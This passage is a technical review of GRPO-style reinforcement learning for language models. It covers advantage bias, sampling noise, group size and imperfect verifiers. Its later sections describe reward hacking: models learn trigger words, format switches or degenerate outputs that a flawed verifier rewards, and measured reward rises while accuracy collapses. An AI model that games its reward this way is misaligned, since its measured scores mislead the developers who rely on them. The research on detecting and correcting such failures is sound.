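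The constant 7/8 appears because each response is included in the mean that GRPO compares it with. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows that multiplying by G/(G − 1) gives the same advantages as comparing each response with the mean of the others. Since the constant is the same for every prompt, it only changes the step size.

Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by the length of each response. That division gives each token in an incorrect 1,000-token response a tenth of the push it would get in a 100-token one. Liu and colleagues argue that this favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones. The division may also make the average update depart from the true gradient even for a single prompt, and the formula for f(p) does not account for this.

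In their main comparison, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had stopped improving much. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect answers on the test benchmarks much shorter. This is good evidence about length but weaker evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once.

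Other experiments compare the two changes more directly, with mixed results. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for a standard run, but these gains were no larger than the usual difference between runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found a clearer benefit from dropping the standard deviation, which raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores for expressing uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average. The results don't contradict each other, because expressing uncertainty is a different task from solving mathematics problems.

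### Are group advantages biased even without the division?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that subtracting the group's mean introduces a bias. They call a prompt hard if its success rate is below one half and easy if it is above. They find that the estimated advantages are, on average, too low for hard prompts and too high for easy ones.

This bias, too, exists only among mixed groups. If a prompt's success rate is 0.1, the average success rate in its mixed groups of eight is about 0.176, because groups with no success are left out. The baseline is then too high and the advantages are too low. Below a success rate of 1/8, this happens in every mixed group, since even one success in eight exceeds the true rate. Yang and colleagues state that the error averages zero over all groups.

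They defend the restriction by arguing that uniform groups produce no update and so don't contribute to learning. But the zeros from those groups are part of the average update. Dr. GRPO's average is exactly 7/8 of the true gradient only because the zeros offset the excess from mixed groups. Removing the bias among mixed groups would therefore generally bias the total, because uniform groups would still contribute nothing.

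Their finding that GRPO underweights correct answers to hard prompts also has a simpler explanation. At a success rate of 0.1, a correct response should get an advantage of 0.9 but gets 0.79 on average, which is 7/8 of the right value. This is the same constant as before, and it applies to prompts of any difficulty. Selection barely affects this average, because nearly every group with a correct response to a hard prompt also has an incorrect one. It mainly affects incorrect responses, which get −0.168 on average instead of −0.1.

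Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that GRPO's full formula underweights hard prompts. This is consistent with the finding that GRPO amplifies hard prompts, because the two analyses use different standards of comparison. Yang and colleagues compare a correct response's advantage with √((1 − p)/p), the value it would have if the algorithm knew the true mean and standard deviation. Using that value leads to the arcsine objective. With groups of eight, GRPO gives hard prompts too little weight for that objective but too much for maximizing the average success rate.

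Their correction, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate of the model's overall success rate. If a group's success rate is below this estimate, HA-DW gives more weight to the group's correct responses and less to its incorrect ones. It does the reverse if the group's rate is above the estimate. The adjustment grows exponentially with the difference between the two rates. For example, if the running estimate is 0.5 and two of eight responses succeed, HA-DW multiplies the correct responses' advantages by 1.28 and the incorrect ones' by 0.78, before applying an overall scaling constant.

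HA-DW raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three group-based algorithms. With GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 46.5% to 48.7%. On one benchmark, the gain came from the hardest problems, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points, while results on easier problems were similar.

Yang and colleagues take the gain on hard problems as indirect evidence of the bias. But a method that favours successes on hard prompts could produce that gain even if the original advantages were unbiased. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed value of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave averages of 47.8% to 48.1%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on tracking the model's progress. The results support HA-DW as a useful way to reweight training, but they don't show that it works by removing a bias.

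### Group advantages and clipping

*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that group advantages break the guarantee of steady improvement that PPO has under ideal conditions. The group's mean estimates the expected reward at the start of a response, but a token's exact advantage depends on the expected reward just before that token. More samples don't remove this difference. In an unclipped update it cancels on average, because it is the same for every possible next token, but clipping can prevent this by treating positive and negative advantages differently.

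Hu and colleagues give an example in which the expected reward is 0 at the start and 10 in a later state. In that later state, a good action has an advantage of +2 and a bad one −5. Measured against the expected reward at the start, these become +12 and +5, so the bad action seems worth encouraging. They conclude that PPO would raise the bad action's probability by up to 20% and so lower the expected reward.

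The example doesn't support this conclusion, because the two actions' probabilities must add up to one. The exact advantages average zero under the old policy, so the good action must start with probability 5/7 and the bad one with 2/7. The clipped objective is highest when the good action's probability has risen by 20%, to 6/7, which leaves 1/7 for the bad one and raises the expected reward.

The ideal guarantee also holds when every advantage in a state is too high by the same amount c, because the earlier argument for PPO still works. The unchanged policy's score and the upper limit on any new policy's score both rise by c, so the best choice still has a true average advantage of at least zero. *SeeUPO* proves that group advantages don't meet the conditions of a standard proof as written, but subtracting c restores those conditions without changing the best policy.

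As before, this holds only if the optimiser can treat each state separately. In real training, an advantage with the wrong sign can put the clipping limit on the wrong side. Hu and colleagues find that the problem disappears when a task has a single response and the algorithm clips the probability ratio of the whole response and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The only decision then comes at the start, where the group's mean is the right baseline.

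## How does sampling noise spoil an update, and does the damage carry over?

An update uses one batch, not the average over every batch the policy might generate. Noise in that batch makes the update point partly in the wrong direction and lowers the average result. One bad update usually does little lasting harm, because the errors in later batches are independent and partly cancel. But if an update makes the policy rarely generate its better responses, the harm can last, because later batches then contain little that could correct the mistake.

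### Noise from prompts and noise from responses

Suppose a batch has B prompts with G responses each. A second batch would give a different gradient estimate, partly because it would contain other prompts and partly because the model would generate other responses. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, separate these two sources for a simplified GRPO, which has no clipping or division by the standard deviation and compares each response with the mean of the others in its group:

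mean squared error = c₁/B + c₂/(B·G) + c₃/(B·G·(G − 1))

The error is the distance between the estimated gradient and the true one. The constant c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs from prompt to prompt, so only more prompts can reduce its effect. The constant c₂ measures how much the contributions of responses to the same prompt would vary even if the prompt's true expected reward were known. The last term is the extra noise from estimating that expected reward from the other responses in the group, and it shrinks quickly as groups grow.

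If the total number of responses is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts. The error is then smallest at G = 1 + √(c₃/c₁). Gong and colleagues estimated the constants partway through training on five tasks. On the school-level word problems of GSM8K, c₃ was about 291 times c₁, so the best group size was about 18. On converting numbers between bases, c₃ was only 7 times c₁, and the best size was about 4. Their ratios imply the following increases in squared error over the best group size:

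| Group size | GSM8K | Base conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 20% |
| 4 | 19% | under 1% |
| 8 | 4% | 20% |
| 16 | under 1% | 74% |
| 32 | 2% | 188% |
| 64 | 10% | 420% |

On GSM8K with groups of eight, the choice of prompts accounts for about 2% of the squared error, and nearly all the rest comes from which responses the model samples. For base conversion, the prompts account for about half. The estimates cover only the last four of the model's 28 layers, so the shares for the whole model may differ.

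*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured the error directly for a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 500 arithmetic questions. Subtracting the group's mean reward gave a much smaller error than using the raw reward. With groups of eight, the error was already close to that of an ideal algorithm that knows each question's true expected reward, and with groups of 32 or 64 it was nearly indistinguishable. The error kept falling as groups grew, but in this test larger groups also meant more responses in total.

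A more accurate gradient doesn't always produce a noticeably better model. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K five times for each group size, with 1,024 responses per update. Accuracy was usually highest with groups of 32, but most differences were not statistically significant. They also argue that the best group size stays the same throughout training. Gong and colleagues, however, found that it changes, and that the size chosen at the start tends to be too large later.

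Gong and colleagues therefore re-estimate the best group size during training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 45.1% on ten mathematics benchmarks. With fixed groups, the average was 43.7% at size 8, 44.2% at 16, 41.4% at 32 and 44.5% at 64. The formula gives a smooth curve with a single minimum, so the dip at 32 is probably variation between runs. The small lead over groups of 64 is therefore weak evidence that the method helps. Their smaller tasks provide stronger evidence, since the method generally did best on them over five runs.

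Developers can also give some prompts more responses than others. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) first generate a few responses to each prompt, then generate the rest only for prompts with a success rate between 12.5% and 75%. With groups of 64 or 128, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many responses as their method to reach a target accuracy. With groups of 16, it needed between almost the same number and 1.4 times as many. The method also drops very easy and very hard prompts from the update, so part of the benefit may come from changing which prompts the model learns from. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the reduction in noise.

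### Why noise lowers the average result

Random errors would help as much as they hurt, on average, if J were a straight slope, but J curves. If J levels off as the policy moves in some direction, an error one way along that direction lowers J more than an equal error the other way raises it.

Suppose the gradient of J changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. Then a step Δ satisfies

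J(θ + Δ) ≥ J(θ) + g·Δ − (L/2)·‖Δ‖²

where g is the true gradient. The algorithm takes the step Δ = α(g + e), where α is the step size and e is an error that averages zero. For N independent samples, the average squared length of e is σ²/N. (Responses to the same prompt are not fully independent, so for a real batch the three-part formula above replaces σ²/N.)

On average, the error disappears from g·Δ, which becomes α‖g‖². It doesn't disappear from the squared length, because squares are never negative. The average of ‖Δ‖² is α²(‖g‖² + σ²/N), which gives

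expected gain ≥ α‖g‖² − (Lα²/2)·(‖g‖² + σ²/N)

In illustrative units with ‖g‖² = 1, L = 1 and σ² = 100, the guaranteed gain is:

| Samples | Step size 0.5 | Step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.36 | +0.09 |
| 100 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| 20 | −0.25 | +0.07 |

These are lower bounds, so a negative number means only that the theorem does not rule out a decrease in J. But if J curves downward by L in every direction, the bound is exact, and an update with 20 samples and a step size of 0.5 makes the policy worse on average, even though its gradient estimate is unbiased.

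A smaller step shrinks the noise penalty faster than the gain, as it does with the surrogate's missing term. The penalty also matters more late in training, when the true gradient is smaller. If ‖g‖² falls to 0.1 and the noise stays the same, the guarantee for 100 samples and a step size of 0.5 drops from +0.25 to −0.09. In practice the noise may fall too. Zhou and colleagues measured smaller gradient errors for more capable models and attribute this to more consistent responses.

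The optimiser, which turns the gradient estimate into a change of parameters, can make the same noise much more harmful. In *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the ratio of the squared length of the average gradient to the variance around it. The ratio was consistently lower for GRPO than for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose steadily with AdamW, the usual optimiser, but collapsed to almost zero with Muon.

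Muon gives every direction in a weight matrix's update about the same size, so directions that contain mostly noise change the weights as much as those with a clear signal. A modified version that suppresses the weaker directions avoided the collapse and did better than AdamW. This supports the explanation, but the modified version also treats attention heads separately, which could account for some of the improvement.

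### How many samples guarantee an improvement?

Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a guarantee for a single update that uses n sampled responses. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ΔJ ≥ √κ·σ_R − C·H·log(|ℛ|/δ) / (c₀·n)

The first term is the improvement that perfect information would allow. It grows with κ, which limits how far the policy may move, and with σ_R, the standard deviation of the reward. The second term is the estimation error, where H is the maximum response length, |ℛ| is the number of reward functions the algorithm chooses between, and C is an unspecified constant. The probability that a response scores at least √κ standard deviations above average is c₀, so the error is large when such responses are rare.

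With at least

n = 2C·H·log(|ℛ|/δ) / (√κ·c₀·σ_R)

responses, the error is at most half of the improvement term, and J rises by at least √κ·σ_R/2.

The required number of samples depends strongly on how the length limit compares with the average number of tokens the model needs to reach a correct solution. It is lowest when the limit is close to that average. If the limit is far too short, successes are rare, and making them four times rarer multiplies the required number by about eight. If the limit is very generous, nearly every response succeeds, so each update can improve the model less, and guaranteeing an improvement takes more samples.

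A developer can't use the theorem to choose a batch size, because C is unknown. The theorem also applies to a different algorithm from GRPO and to a reward that is higher for earlier solutions. The paper leaves the usual reward of 0 or 1 as an open problem. In the paper's GRPO experiments, accuracy rose sharply once the length limit reached about the average solution length and levelled off beyond about 1.5 times that length. This fits the theory's broad pattern, but the experiments measured accuracy after whole runs, not the gain from single updates.

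### How a lucky sample can take over

The updated policy generates the next batch, so an error in one update can affect what the algorithm can learn later. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) call this interaction between sampling and updating a "vicious circle" in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*.

The policy studied here chooses one of a fixed set of responses, each with its own score. A response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Natural policy gradient, an idealised relative of TRPO and PPO, samples one response and adds η·r/π to its score, where r is its reward, π is its current probability and η is the step size. Dividing by π makes the update correct on average, because the algorithm samples rare responses less often but makes larger changes to their scores for the same reward.

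Suppose there are two responses, a mediocre one with a reward of 0.5 and a good one with a reward of 1. Each starts with a probability of 0.5, and η = 1. If the algorithm samples the mediocre response first, that response's probability rises to 0.73. A second mediocre sample raises it to 0.84, and a third to 0.91. The good response becomes less likely each time, although the algorithm has never sampled it. Multiplying the probabilities of drawing the mediocre response at every step shows that about 24% of runs never sample the good one.

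Yet the first update raises expected reward on average, from 0.75 to 0.79. Expected reward falls to 0.63 after a mediocre sample but rises to 0.94 after a good one. An algorithm can therefore improve on average at the first step and still leave a substantial fraction of runs permanently stuck.

Mei and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient, when it learns from sampled responses, has a positive probability of settling on any response, including the worst. With exact gradients, it would always find the best one, and quickly. Ordinary policy gradient is slower, but its probability of being far from the best policy shrinks to zero. For a sampled response with reward r and probability π, its update has size r(1 − π), which shrinks as π approaches 1, so the alternatives keep getting sampled. Mei and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that learns only from its own samples must sometimes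 fail to find the best policy if it can close the gap to that policy faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

A baseline can remove the problem. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, a 2023 follow-up, subtracts the policy's current expected reward from each sample's reward before the update. In the example, a mediocre sample then counts as 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.38 instead of rising. The paper proves that natural policy gradient with this baseline finds the best response with probability one. If the rewards themselves are noisy, the step size must also be small enough. The baseline prevents lock-in by making the updates less aggressive, even though the variance of the gradient estimate can still be arbitrarily large.

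### Does this happen in language models?

GRPO's group mean estimates that baseline, and a group of identical rewards produces no update, so GRPO would not repeat the runaway in the example. But if a group contains a correct response and some incorrect ones, GRPO reinforces that correct response, possibly at the expense of correct responses missing from the group, and the group mean doesn't prevent this.

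On the divisibility prompt, for instance, most correct responses might compute 33 + 20 − 6. A rarer method is to add the 14 multiples of 5 that are not multiples of 3 to the 33 multiples of 3. Suppose the model is right 25% of the time and uses the rarer method in 2% of all its responses. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give a formula for the probability that a group is mixed but doesn't contain the rare method:

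(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

With p = 0.25 and τ = 0.02, this probability is 35% for groups of 2, 75% for groups of 8, 52% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 128. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare method. Many developers use groups of 8, which is close to the worst case.

Plyusov and colleagues also show that the total probability of correct responses can rise while correct responses not sampled in the group become less likely. In a simulation with 128,000 possible responses, of which 10,000 were correct, the success rate rose for every group size, but with intermediate group sizes most of the correct responses lost probability. Their language-model results follow the same pattern. Increasing the group size from 2 to 8 raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt but lowered the chance of solving it at least once in 256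 attempts.

This kind of narrowing doesn't necessarily reduce J, because a policy that always uses one correct method still earns the full reward. Narrowing matters when a model gets several attempts, or when a different problem needs a method the model has lost. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared models undergoing reinforcement learning with their original versions, using the same number of samples per training question for both. The models in training eventually solved fewer questions than the originals, and their answers became less varied even on questions they had never solved. In Huo, Wang and colleagues' *SPS* (2026), a model's chance of solving a competition problem within 128 attempts did not rise steadily during GRPO training.

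These experiments show that training narrows what a model generates, but not that chance determines which kinds of solution remain. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), models that could solve problems either in ordinary language or by writing code gradually stopped using code. The paper attributes this to training amplifying the solutions that were already most likely, which would favour the same kind of solution in every run.

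Exact updates can also narrow a policy. In the simple model with one score per response, the exact gradient pushes a common correct response harder than a rare one, in proportion to their probabilities. Huo and colleagues describe another cause of narrowing that doesn't depend on luck: lowering the probability of an already unlikely response mostly raises that of the dominant one. Testing whether luck plays a part would require training from the same model several times with different random seeds and checking whether different answers become dominant.

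In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of noise by rewarding every sampled response equally, which removes the signal and makes the average update zero. Suppose two responses each have a probability of 50%, and a noisy update is equally likely to change the split to 60–40 or 40–60. The average is still 50–50, but both outcomes are less even than before. They prove that entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability, falls on average under a condition on how entropy curves along each update, though an individual update can still raise it. Noise can therefore narrow a policy even when the updates are unbiased, but the result doesn't establish how much of the narrowing in ordinary training comes from noise.

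### Why one bad update need not harm a run

Errors from independent batches point in different directions, while the useful part of each update tends to point the same way. If each update contains one unit of signal and ten units of random error, the accumulated signal and error are about equal after 100 updates. After 10,000 updates, the signal adds up to 10,000 units and the error to about 1,000.

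Many small steps can therefore average out noise much as one large batch does. In the earlier illustration, suppose J curves downward by exactly L in every direction. One step of size 0.5 with 20 samples loses 0.25 on average. Ten steps of size 0.05, each with 20 new samples, gain about 0.28, close to the 0.31 gained by one large step that uses all 200 samples.

This argument depends on the sampling noise being independent from round to round. *Break Step* (2026) shows this by repeatedly fine-tuning models on their own output, without rewards. When every round replayed the same random seed, and therefore the same sampling noise, seven models from five families quickly lost most of their variety in wording. With independent seeds and no other change, all seven kept it through three rounds. Three rounds are too few to rule out the slower narrowing that Huang, Yan and colleagues describe.

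Zhou and colleagues prove a version of the argument for whole training runs. With a constant step size, their bound on the gap to the best policy shrinks to a floor that is roughly proportional to the step size and the gradient error. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the bound falls toward zero at the same rate. But the proof assumes that the gradient is small only when J is close to its maximum. A policy that almost always gives the same mediocre response violates this assumption, because its gradient is close to zero while J is still far below the maximum.

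## What happens when the rewards themselves are wrong?

More samples reduce sampling noise, but they can't correct a verifier's mistakes. They only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Random mistakes mostly slow training down, but if the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn to exploit, training can raise the measured reward while accuracy collapses.

### False positives, false negatives and the Youden index

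A false positive is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Let FP be the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts and FN the share of correct responses that it rejects. If the model's true success rate on a prompt is p, its average measured reward is

q = FP · (1 − p) + (1 − FN) · p = FP + Y · p, with Y = 1 − FP − FN

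Y, the Youden index, is the average reward for a correct response (1 − FN) minus the average reward for an incorrect one (FP). With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, correct responses receive 0.8 on average and incorrect ones 0.1, so Y is 0.7.

If the errors are random, FP and FN stay the same as the policy changes, so the gradient of q is Y times the gradient of p. If Y is 0.7, the average update still points the right way but is 70% of its full length, before any division by the standard deviation.

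Real verifiers make different kinds of errors. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model acting as verifier produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Subtracting both error rates from 1 gives an index of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

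Even when the index is high, most of the rewards can go to wrong answers. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of public tests, the few example tests that come with a programming problem. On one benchmark, the tests accepted every correct program and only about 12% of the incorrect ones, which gives an index of 0.88. But the 4-billion-parameter model wrote so few correct programs that 64.5% of the accepted programs were wrong.

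### Learning turns into unlearning at zero

Rad and colleagues model training as a competition between correct and incorrect responses to a prompt. In the simplest version, GRPO changes the success rate at a speed proportional to

(Y / σ) · p² · (1 − p)², with σ = √(q(1 − q))

Everything here except the index Y is positive, so the sign of Y determines whether the success rate rises or falls. If Y is above zero, the success rate climbs towards 100%, however noisy the verifier is. If Y is zero, correct and incorrect responses earn the same on average, and the success rate only drifts randomly. If Y is below zero, incorrect responses earn more and the success rate falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues summarise the case above zero as "rate, not fate", because noise changes the speed of learning but not where it ends. However, if the algorithm also penalises distance from the original model,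 noise lowers the final accuracy, because it weakens the reward signal but not the penalty.

They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy on separate validation problems.

| Youden index | False positives | False negatives | Final accuracy |
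|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

The collapse at −0.1 is also much larger than the formula suggests. For a prompt with a success rate of 12.8%, the push away from correct responses should be about an eighth as strong as the push towards them in the 16.0% run. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, it may have written more responses that ran past the length limit. The software gave those a reward of zero even if they were on the way to a correct answer, which would add false negatives and lower the index further.

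### Why false positives cost more

The two settings with an index of 0.3 ended 1.4 points apart. Rad and colleagues attribute this to the speeds their theory predicts late in training, but those speeds favour the setting without false negatives, which did worse. The division by σ explains the gap better.

At a success rate of 12.8%, a 70% false-negative rate leaves only about 4% of responses with a reward, so a correct response that is rewarded gets a large advantage. With a 70% false-positive rate, about 74% of responses earn a reward, so a correct one gets only a small advantage. In very large groups, the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of incorrect ones by 1.56 in the first case and 0.68 in the second.

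In groups of eight, which the experiment used, the average push is only about 25% stronger with false negatives. But false positives make about 91% of groups mixed, compared with 27%, so they add far more noise to the update. The formula predicts that false negatives do more harm than false positives on prompts the model solves more than half the time, but the model's accuracy in the experiment was too low to test this.

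### Errors the model can learn to trigger

The Youden index settles the direction only if the error rates stay fixed. If they depend on what the model writes, the gradient of the measured reward has two more terms:

∇q = Y · ∇p + (1 − p) · ∇FP − p · ∇FN

The first term improves accuracy. The second makes incorrect responses more likely to pass, and the third makes correct responses less likely to fail. An algorithm that maximises measured reward follows all three, and a large enough second term can outweigh the first.

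Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by planting errors in a verifier for sums of decimal numbers, where the true answer is always available. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DAPO for 500 steps, with these results on new sums:

| Verifier | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Accepts 50% of incorrect answers at random | 82.2% |
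| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% |
| Accepts incorrect answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

Accuracy before training was 20.6%, so training with the "python" verifier destroyed nearly all of the model's initial ability. The verifier's index never fell below zero because the verifier never rejected a correct answer, but its false-positive rate rose as more responses contained the word. Once every response contains it, every reward is 1 and the groups produce no signal that could restore accuracy.

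The two trigger words had different effects because the model behaved differently when it used each one. It put "Certainly" at the start of an otherwise mostly correct solution. With "python", it wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger. It is negative if those responses tend to be worse than the others in their group.

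They then trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with about 60 different three-word triggers, one per run. Triggers that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. When it was rewarded, the model learned to repeat the prompt, which left it with 2% accuracy. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of the initial responses. It disappeared during training, and accuracy reached 89%. With "to the result", which was common and had a positive conditional advantage, accuracy stopped rising at 68%.

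The error rate at the start of training is a poor predictor of the outcome. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produces fewer false positives than accepting them on both sides, yet it led to worse models, especially with OLMo. An error also does less harm when the trigger works only some of the time. When "python" earned an undeserved reward in 80% of cases, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the model didn't exploit the trigger at all. One plausible reason is that solving problems correctly, which the model does more than 85% of the time after good training, eventually earns more reward than using the trigger.

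Errors that reject correct answers are easier for a model to work around. When the verifier rejected everything in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. The third term of the gradient causes this switch, which doesn't harm the model's arithmetic, although few developers would want the change of language.

Models can also learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report that after Zhao and colleagues trained a model with a language model as judge, 94.26% of its responses consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Li, Wu and Liu also used a judge, and 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. The runs differed only in their random seed, so whether a model learns to exploit a weakness can depend on chance.

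### A false improvement

Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.30 and the verifier has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. The average measured reward is

0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.31

An update then lowers accuracy to 0.25, but the new incorrect responses are more convincing and the false-positive rate rises to 30%. The average measured reward becomes

0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.425

Measured reward has risen by about 0.12, while true expected reward has fallen by 0.05. The loss of accuracy lowers measured reward by 0.035, and the extra false positives raise it by 0.15. A much smaller increase in false positives would have hidden the loss, since measured reward would have been unchanged at a false-positive rate of about 14.7%.

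This update would pass a check that scores the new policy with the same verifier, and a larger test sample would only increase confidence in that result. The Youden index doesn't reveal the problem either, because it falls from 0.7 to 0.5 but stays well above zero. However, the share of accepted responses that are correct drops from 77% to 47%, so a developer who inspected a few dozen accepted responses with a more reliable method would probably notice the problem.

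The check can also refuse a real improvement. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.35, but the checker often rejects the new solutions' format, so false negatives rise from 20% to 40%. Measured reward then falls to 0.275.

In real training, the measured reward sometimes rises without a matching gain in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a run by Ye and colleagues that rewarded the model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a milder case, in which the model's most frequent wrong answer replaced the answer key for some training problems. Llama models reached high training rewards but did poorly on new problems, while Qwen models still generalised with almost every key wrong.

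### Why some experiments find noise harmless

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 still peaked at 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for correct rewards. At 50%, where the index is zero, training failed.

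Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% accuracy when the rewards were reversed on 30% of questions. Its index was 0.4, twice that of the successful Qwen run, so the theory predicts slow learning instead of collapse. But the theory describes the average update, and sampling noise can more easily overwhelm a weaker signal.

The Qwen result is weaker evidence about verifiers than it seems, because the model had little to learn. Lv and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking any answers. Accuracy still rose from about 5% to a peak of 70.21%, then fell as responses grew too long to finish. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore came from bringing out an ability the model already had, which even a poor reward can do.

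*Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that models tolerated bad rewards on tasks they already handled well. Qwen2.5-7B tolerated them in mathematics and Llama-3.1-8B did not, but both improved on two easier kinds of logic problem even with random rewards.

Another possibility is that Qwen models saw the test problems before reinforcement learning began. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points out that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 do not carry over to Llama or OLMo. Gupta and Joshi report from the same work that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.60% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. Memorisation would make almost any reward look useful on that benchmark, but it would not explain Llama's gains on the logic problems. Both explanations may therefore be partly right, and Gupta and Joshi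 consider the question open.

The type of error matters as well. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a model's wrong answers as answer keys. They first rechecked an existing set of supposedly wrong keys and removed 16.4% of them, mostly because those answers were correct. After training on the remaining 12,769 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on other competition problems, even though its average training reward was 149% higher.

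A wrong answer key is worse than a random error because it rejects every correct answer to that question and accepts one particular mistake. The index for the question is then negative if the model sometimes makes that mistake. Training on wrong keys alone still raised the model's accuracy in a single attempt, although by the theory it should have made the model worse. The gain was about as large as when Zhu and Kang rewarded the model only for putting its answer in a box. The model probably learned the expected format and little else, since its chance of solving a problem in several attempts fell below that of the original model.

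Even for random errors, it matters whether the verifier misjudges whole groups or single responses. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping the rewards of single responses would have little effect on the final result. Gupta and Joshi report the opposite from programming experiments by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye. Flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the run without errors, but flipping those of 10% of single responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is likely because GRPO calculates each response's advantage relative to its group. A group of eight correct responses gives no training signal if all of its rewards are 1 or all are 0. If the verifier rejects just one of the eight, GRPO gives that correct response an advantage of about −2.65.

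### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, a simple formula recovers the true reward on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the backward correction:

corrected reward = (measured reward − FP) / Y

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the corrected reward is 1.286 for an accepted response and −0.143 for a rejected one. The average reward is then exactly 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. The correction requires both error rates, and it magnifies noise when their sum is close to 1, because it divides by 1 minus that sum.

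Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, FN. It gives accepted responses a weight of FN and rejected ones a weight of FN − 1, or +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is then 0 for correct responses and −0.7 for incorrect ones, so the average update has the right direction and is Y times as long as it would be with error-free rewards.

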